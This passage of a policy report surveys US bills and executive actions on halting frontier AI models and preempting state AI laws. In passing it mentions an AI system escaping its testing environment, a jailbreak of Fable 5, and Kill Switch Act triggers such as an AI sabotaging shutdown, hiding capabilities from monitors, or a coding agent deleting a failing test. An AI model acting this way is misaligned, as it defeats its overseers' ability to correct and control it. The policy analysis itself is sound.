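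The trigger is also loose, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model can pose a present risk of a disaster that is years away, so a Secretary might claim power over any model with a material chance of causing one. A court could insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the government could cite the definition to argue for the broader reading.

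Even so, the process would give developers more protection than they have now. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock notes that this in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, with no due process. Under the bill, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court an order that was issued under another law but based in substantial part on such a risk. An administration might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

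How readily the government used the power would depend on who was Secretary. Bullock noted in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still do the following:

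- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate businesses and people that use AI systems, as long as they put no duties on developers concerning how they build, test or release models;
- protect minors from harms arising from AI, including through age checks and rules on self-harm content;
- decide how state governments buy and use AI.

HB 286, a failed Utah bill by Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Section 9 would block those requirements but would probably spare the bill's child protection plans for chatbots. The bill's right for whistleblowers to sue also seems to fall outside the three areas, as do the similar protections in California's SB 53. A state might even be able to pass SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, since that is not a rule on disclosure, audits or reporting,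 though developers would surely contest it.

Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the bill does not mention them. Because the clause refers to "new" obligations, a state could argue that it does not affect laws already in force. Clearer wording would avoid years of litigation over that word.

Section 9 also leaves a gap below the threshold for frontier models. Its limits on state law cover every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Federal law would not require a developer just under that threshold to have a catastrophic risk plan, and states could not require one either. The gap would grow if the Under Secretary raised the threshold.

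The draft's preemption would have expired three years after enactment, a limit Trahan's office defended as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The introduced bill sets no expiry date for preemption, in section 9 or elsewhere, but the change still causes confusion. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption clause in the bill at a panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If that is right, the objection is stronger against a clause that never expires.

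### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue one national standard would protect the public and give companies clear rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office stresses that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office introducing the bill. The example supports the bill's wider definition of an incident.

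Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, based on a broader argument for federal action. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, Bullock argued, only the federal government will have the staff, money and authority to deal with it, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. A federal office that starts now with audits and reports would be ready for harder tasks later. Even if the Commerce Department ran the system badly at first, the legal powers would exist when officials became willing to use them.

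Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good because it took power from the states. Trahan's office presented the draft as overriding a short list of laws on model development and preserving rules on what happens after release. Bullock expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. Courts might likewise strike down a state rule on chatbots if a developer could obey it only by changing how it trained a model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas and Colorado law and might override many states' child safety rules. Bullock saw a greater loss in the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the dangers became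 clearer.

Section 9 of the introduced bill addresses much of this. It expressly protects child safety laws, and it comes close to what Bullock called a "very reasonable compromise", a one-to-one exchange in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects. But Bullock also feared that Congress would lock in a 2026 framework that would not suit later models. The introduced bill is worse than the draft on that point, since its preemption would last until Congress voted to end it.

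The narrower clause won over some critics. According to a release archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, had concerns about the draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, while still asking for improvements. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also moved from criticism to support. Others objected to preemption in principle. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

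The draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal law, which Bullock considered too narrow because a legal activity can also be dangerous. The introduced bill has no whistleblower protection. It would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstated the problem when it objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could use that channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it. SB 53 would protect some of these employees in California, while those elsewhere would depend on whatever protection other laws offered.

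### Trahan's November rewrite

On November 19, 2026, after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised to release the text later, according to Targeted News Service. The main change is that the bill would now preempt only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

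A federal floor would remove most of Bullock's objection, because states could respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But it would give companies less of the uniformity they want, since they could still face 50 sets of stricter rules. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stricter, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises as an open question.

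California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than a 72-hour one, but audit requirements are harder to compare. Illinois requires audits of any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal bill as introduced requires them of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each test covers some companies that the other misses. If courts compared whole statutes, Illinois might lose its entire law. If they compared one provision at a time, the state could keep the parts that went further than the federal law, but developers would have to work out which state rules still applied.

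As of early December, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The House referred the original bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no later step. Trahan, who sits on Energy and Commerce, will have to introduce the new version in the next Congress. The Democratic majority in the House could pass the bill without Obernolte, but the bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

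## Other plans in Congress to restrict or halt dangerous models

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Seven other plans take different approaches. The narrowest would require officials to persuade a judge before halting anything, and the widest would permanently ban a whole class of AI. Two of the seven, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, are bills before the outgoing Congress. The other five are drafts, outlines and announcements.

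| Plan | What would stop a model | Penalty | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge's order, at the Commerce Department's request | Contempt of court for defying the order | Overrides some laws on frontier AI | Private draft, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Up to $20 million a day | Overrides only open-records laws | Introduced July 2026 |
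| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | A government decision that a company can challenge in court | Not settled | Would override some laws on AI risks | No text published by mid-September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A developer's failure to take part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day | No preemption clause | Introduced September 2025 |
| Cantwell framework | The lack of a successful independent audit | Not settled | Silent | Outline, October 2026 |
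| Amodei's proposal | An automatic wait, or a government block on training | Not settled | Not settled | Essay, November 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar ban | The ban itself | Not settled | Not settled | Announced September 2026 |

### A judge's order before any halt

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote the narrowest plan and showed the draft to a few congressional offices before Politico made it public on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend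 a model's development, release or internal use.

Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster as large as those the state laws cover, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Chemical and nuclear weapons, which the state laws cover, are not included. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, but nobody knows of any plot. The developer could argue that a catastrophe is possible but not imminent, and it might well win.

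Anthropic has since described a broader aim. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wants Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That test would cover the pathogen case even without a plot. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic will also reconsider its risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator.

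Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino says the draft preserves state liability law and rules on child protection and whistleblowers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June, Anthropic had opposed any preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework the company was then proposing.

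Critics doubt that the draft is strong enough to justify the exchange. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would give officials almost no power to write rules and less power to stop a model. The blogger thezvi was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that Anthropic seemed to fear enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against the whole industry.

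### A shutdown order after an incident

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would make large AI companies maintain the technical means to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut those systems down. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need a judge's approval.

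Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary could act only after determining that one of these incidents had already happened outside a test:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
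- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad and requires no harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably meets it. Yet the bill has no trigger for a danger that testers have found but that has not yet led to an incident, so in the pathogen example the Secretary would have to wait for one.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face hack and to the June export restrictions on Anthropic models with advanced hacking skills. The bill's wording fits the Hugging Face case fairly well, though OpenAI might argue that the hack began inside a test. It does not fit the Anthropic case, because the bill does not count a dangerous ability alone as an incident.

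An order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and the bill sets no expiration date for it. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines could reach $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

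The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and offers it to outsiders. A model that a company uses only internally therefore seems exempt. This is a serious gap, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

### A duty of care with government testers

Sens. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government intervene before an incident occurs. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

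The duty resembles the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, but federal officials could check compliance themselves. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give officials and how to involve the courts. If officials had to prove their case before a block took effect, the plan would be nearly as narrow as Anthropic's. If the company had to sue to lift the block, officials could halt a release on their own judgment.

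The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk (2026) relayed. Cruz had also canceled a committee vote due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. President Trump said in September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggests he would not sign the bill. The Senate then left for the election without advancing a broad AI package. In January, Thune will lose his post as majority leader and Cruz his committee chair, so Democrats will decide whether to continue the draft.

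### Conditions on every release

Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program and giving the department the information it requests. A company that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

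The bill blocks a model's release if the developer fails to cooperate, not if the model is found to be dangerous. It sets no score that a system must reach, so a developer could hand over everything, do badly in the tests and still release the model. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the program is meant to give Congress empirical data for later decisions on oversight. This data would help show what a permanent regulator should look for. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, supports the bill largely on those grounds. But the department would have to return to Congress for the power to act on bad results.

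Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would bar powerful models from sale or public use until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes voluntary standards, would set these standards to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and agents that escape from testing environments. In the pathogen example, a model could fail the audit even if no one had shown that an attack was imminent.

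The outline leaves the extent of this power unclear. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* notes that the outline's introduction makes an audit a condition of release, but its later passage on auditing does not clearly repeat the condition. Cato, a libertarian think tank, warns that mandatory audits would become an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, and would threaten speech and innovation. It also faults the outline for not addressing preemption. A finished bill would have to specify who could overrule an auditor and how large an update must be to require a new audit.

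As well as audits, Cantwell wants legal accountability for foreseeable harms, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. She chaired the committee until 2025 and is well placed to lead it again, which probably gives her outline better prospects in the new Senate than the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft. In the House, Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed certifying new models, imposing criminal penalties on companies and creating a new federal agency, according to Semafor.

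### Limits on development itself

A company barred from releasing a dangerous model could still use it internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause.

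The wait would apply even if no one had found the particular model dangerous. How much it slowed developers would depend on how fast they were moving. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the rule could lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The actual delay would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model. Congress would have to define "much stronger" and give inspectors a way to see which models were doing research inside a company. Anthropic's draft bill has no such rule. Cimino said in October that Amodei's earlier ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation.

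The plan that goes furthest comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas. On September 3, they announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. An official would still have to decide whether the ban covered a particular system, but could not approve a banned system on the grounds that it had large benefits or good safeguards.

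The ban's reach would depend on how the bill defines the systems it covers. According to a summary reported by WLRN, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. Current models already beat most people at many mental tasks, so a court could read the first part to cover products now on sale. If the final text required a system to match people at everything, a company could point to some remaining weakness and keep building. Developers also cannot be sure before training how capable a model will be, so a ban on development needs a test that can be applied before then, such as a limit on computing power.

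### The argument over a power to halt

The best reason to let the government stop a model is that some harms can't be undone. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed ten million people, a court that valued each life at $10 million would have to award $100 trillion. No developer could pay that much, and no payment could compensate the people who died. A developer might stop the model voluntarily, but it would bear the whole cost of stopping while rivals kept selling.

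The government already halts models without a law designed for the purpose. Its export restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted until June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June, adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission to release a model. It argued that officials would always refuse without a standard. A statute could therefore protect developers as well as the public if it set a known test and barred officials from bypassing that test.

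Officials will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerous, and evaluators flag 90% of the dangerous models but also 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 15% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

Halting all of them could still make sense. If each dangerous model would otherwise cause a loss of $100 billion, a halt would prevent about $15 billion in losses on average, so it would be worth doing even at a cost of $5 billion. If the loss were only $10 billion, the average benefit would fall to $1.5 billion, and the same halt would not be worth its cost. This favors reserving the power for catastrophes and using the mildest measure that works. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well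 as graduated measures, including a switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

Political misuse is harder to dismiss, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, the first company it stopped. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the June export restrictions. That does not prove the restrictions were retaliation, but it shows why a company might not trust officials to judge the evidence fairly. Bullock called rulemaking and emergency shutdowns the easiest powers for a hostile president to abuse, and thought that even someone who took safety seriously could reasonably want to weaken them if they distrusted the executive.

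Requiring a judge's prior approval is better than giving the government no power to halt a model. Approval need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. Judges would still have to weigh technical and perhaps classified evidence, and many would defer to the government on national security. But officials would have to state their reasons under oath before a company lost its main product. The Kill Switch Act offers much weaker protection, because an order without an expiry date could ruin a company before the appeals court ruled.

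Critics also fear that the largest companies will get the regulator to serve their interests, perhaps by supporting rules that burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, objected that Anthropic's draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT. Congress can largely avoid hurting startups with a size test. Anthropic's June framework covered only developers of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

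It is harder to prevent a regulator from going easy on the companies it depends on. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and employ most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models. Officials may end up relying on a developer's own experts to judge whether its model is safe. Anthropic's draft is especially vulnerable to this problem because only Commerce could go to court. If the department did nothing after an evaluator's warning, no other federal official could act. Congress could reduce that risk and keep the judge as a check by also letting the evaluator or a state attorney general ask the court for an order.

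## The case for few rules and one national standard

President Trump, much of the technology industry and several free-market think tanks oppose most of the bills described so far. They want Congress to regulate AI lightly and to stop the states from regulating AI models at all. Congress has not passed such a law, but these opponents have largely set executive branch policy since January 2025, so the country has nearly two years' experience with their approach.

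### Why supporters want few rules

Trump made most of the case for few rules and one national standard in his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that state-by-state regulation creates 50 different regimes, which are hardest for start-ups to follow. State legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025, and at least 18 states have enacted substantive AI laws, according to Digital Health Insights.

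Complying with many laws takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. Suppose a company needs two lawyers and an engineer to keep up with the laws, at a total cost of $1 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $10 billion, so rules meant to restrain large companies can protect them from smaller rivals. This is a fair objection to state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to small firms, but a weak one to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

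Supporters also object that one state can end up governing the others. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California law can change what people in Texas use, though Texans cannot vote California's legislators out. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and concludes that states should not regulate it. This is a good argument for a single national law, but it doesn't settle how strict that law should be, because a strict federal statute would end the patchwork of state laws as well as a light one would.

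The argument for a light national standard rests mainly on China. Trump wrote in the December order that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. How much this matters depends on how much a rule slows developers. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time. Waiting for an auditor's approval before every release, as Sen. Cantwell proposes, could take months, which makes the concern about China much stronger.

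Supporters also fear that Congress will choose the wrong rules if it acts too soon. Trump described AI as in its "earliest days", and a threshold that looks sensible now may cover the wrong models in three years. The White House would rely on existing agencies that know a particular industry, on standards that companies develop, and on regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under relaxed rules. This could work well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because medical regulators already understand the setting. It is less clear which existing agency would deal with a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen.

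### Three attempts in Congress and an executive order

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. Opposition to preempting state laws in principle was probably weaker than that margin suggests, because advocates of preemption soon tried again. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) reports that Sen. Ted Cruz and others also failed to attach preemption to the annual defense policy law. In March 2026, House Republican leaders and the administration hoped to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Congress has still not passed preemption.

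Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favors a national framework, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". The history of other technologies supports that objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have typically had bipartisan support.

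Trump signed the December order after these defeats in Congress. He could not preempt state laws himself, since only Congress or an agency acting under a statute can do that, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce.
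- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny the states that had them part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.

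State laws on frontier AI were a possible target. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

Both Republicans and Democrats criticized the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order cannot block states and that Florida would keep regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Gov. Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Many governors, members of Congress and civil society groups questioned the order's legal basis and objected to its threats to states' funding.

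Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that Commerce and the FTC both missed their March 11 deadline. On July 1, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

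Pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado had banned "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department and xAI sued over the law. In May, before any court had ruled, Gov. Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado might have rewritten its law anyway, but a state that expects a long federal lawsuit has a reason to compromise even if it thinks it would win.

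### The March framework and developers' liability

The December order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published one on March 20, 2026. Under the proposal, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. States could still enforce general laws against AI developers, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. They could also decide where data centers go and how their own governments use AI.

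The framework contains very little on catastrophic risk. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It proposes no duty for developers to publish a safety plan, report an incident or hire an auditor. Because it would also bar states from regulating AI development, it would probably end the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws without replacing them. Thierer's objection to the moratorium therefore applies to the framework too.

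The White House proposed that states should not penalize AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes this as shielding developers from lawsuits and reports that the industry welcomed it. The law firm Proskauer likens it to a liability shield and compares it with Section 230, the federal law that prevents courts from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post.

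The shield's reach depends on the meaning of "penalize". The word clearly covers fines, but it may not cover damages in a negligence suit, which compensate the victim, and the framework separately lets states enforce general laws against developers. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon. If "penalize" excludes damages, the attorney general could not fine the developer, but the victims' families could still sue it. If Congress adopted a reading that includes damages, the families could sue only the terrorist, who would be unlikely to have much money. Neither reading would protect a developer whose model escaped its control and caused harm without any third party's involvement.

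The framework also warns, in its section on protecting children, against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. This warning appears beside one about vague standards for permissible content, so it is weak evidence of how the White House wants to handle liability for catastrophic harm. Digital Health Insights nonetheless treats it as part of a general position on AI liability, and links it to David Sacks's view that broad liability would discourage investment.

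Not all Republicans agreed with the White House. Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had released a draft that would make developers more liable, according to Manatt. A week after the framework came out, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republican members of Congress disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children.

### Voluntary reviews of new models

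According to Bullock, the administration changed its position in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Bullock argues that officials had until then mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and concentrated on overriding state laws. After the announcement, they began planning for federal reviews of new models.

Trump was due to sign an order on such reviews on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Lawfare cites an official who said Sacks, who had left the government by then, "derailed it" with a phone call that morning.

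Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

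The order expressly creates no power to require a license or approval. Its tests cover only hacking, so they would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Officials can change the threshold without asking Congress as models improve, which partly answers the worry about fixing standards too early.

The administration had finished its framework for these reviews by early August, according to Fortune (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept the rules private and that smaller developers objected. Officials have a reason to hide the details of a hacking test, but a small company cannot easily prepare for rules it hasn't seen, while a large one that meets officials regularly can ask about them. Even a voluntary system can therefore favor big firms.

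### Restrictions without an AI statute

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the administration imposed a licensing requirement under another law. On June 12, the government sent Anthropic a letter invoking export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

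Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic and the Commerce Department described the danger differently. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the risk, and the letter contained no evidence that could be used to check its account. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step toward objective standards for all frontier models (Swift, 2026,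 *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also said that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On June 26, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. It lifted both restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Officials also pressed OpenAI in June to limit the launch of its newest model to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which cites a Politico report.

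The Pentagon had also relied on older laws, two procurement statutes, when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal judge in California struck down the part of the designation based on one statute for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the part based on the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

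Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the result as a set of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. A company could follow every rule it knew of and still lose a product to a sudden intervention.

### Why some in the industry now want a law

Many technology investors had backed Trump because they feared Biden's AI policies. By late June, executives at frontier developers told Politico that the Trump administration's case-by-case decisions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One called the outcome "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said there was a real need for a formal process. An adviser to several developers said companies feared the White House might retaliate if they pressed it for clearer rules.

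Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls are meant for defined uses, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to a whole service. It calls for the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and for Congress to write them into law. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also asks Congress to decide who may shut down a model. Brookings would combine clear federal rules with targeted preemption.

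Some supporters of few rules drew the opposite lesson. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes a post in which Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that unexplained use of export controls would lead companies to hold back new models. They objected to the intervention itself, so a statute that gave officials the same power with better procedures would not satisfy them. But to prevent a repeat, Congress would still have to pass a statute restricting the older laws.

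The episode also renewed interest in AI oversight among members of Congress. Sen. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said everyone was realizing that some government oversight was necessary. Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said the country should not simply trust companies when the risk could be catastrophic. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said he would support mandatory reviews. All three remarks appear in Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a repost of a Politico article. On June 18, House members from both parties wrote to the administration asking why it had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026).

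### The September accord and the October task force

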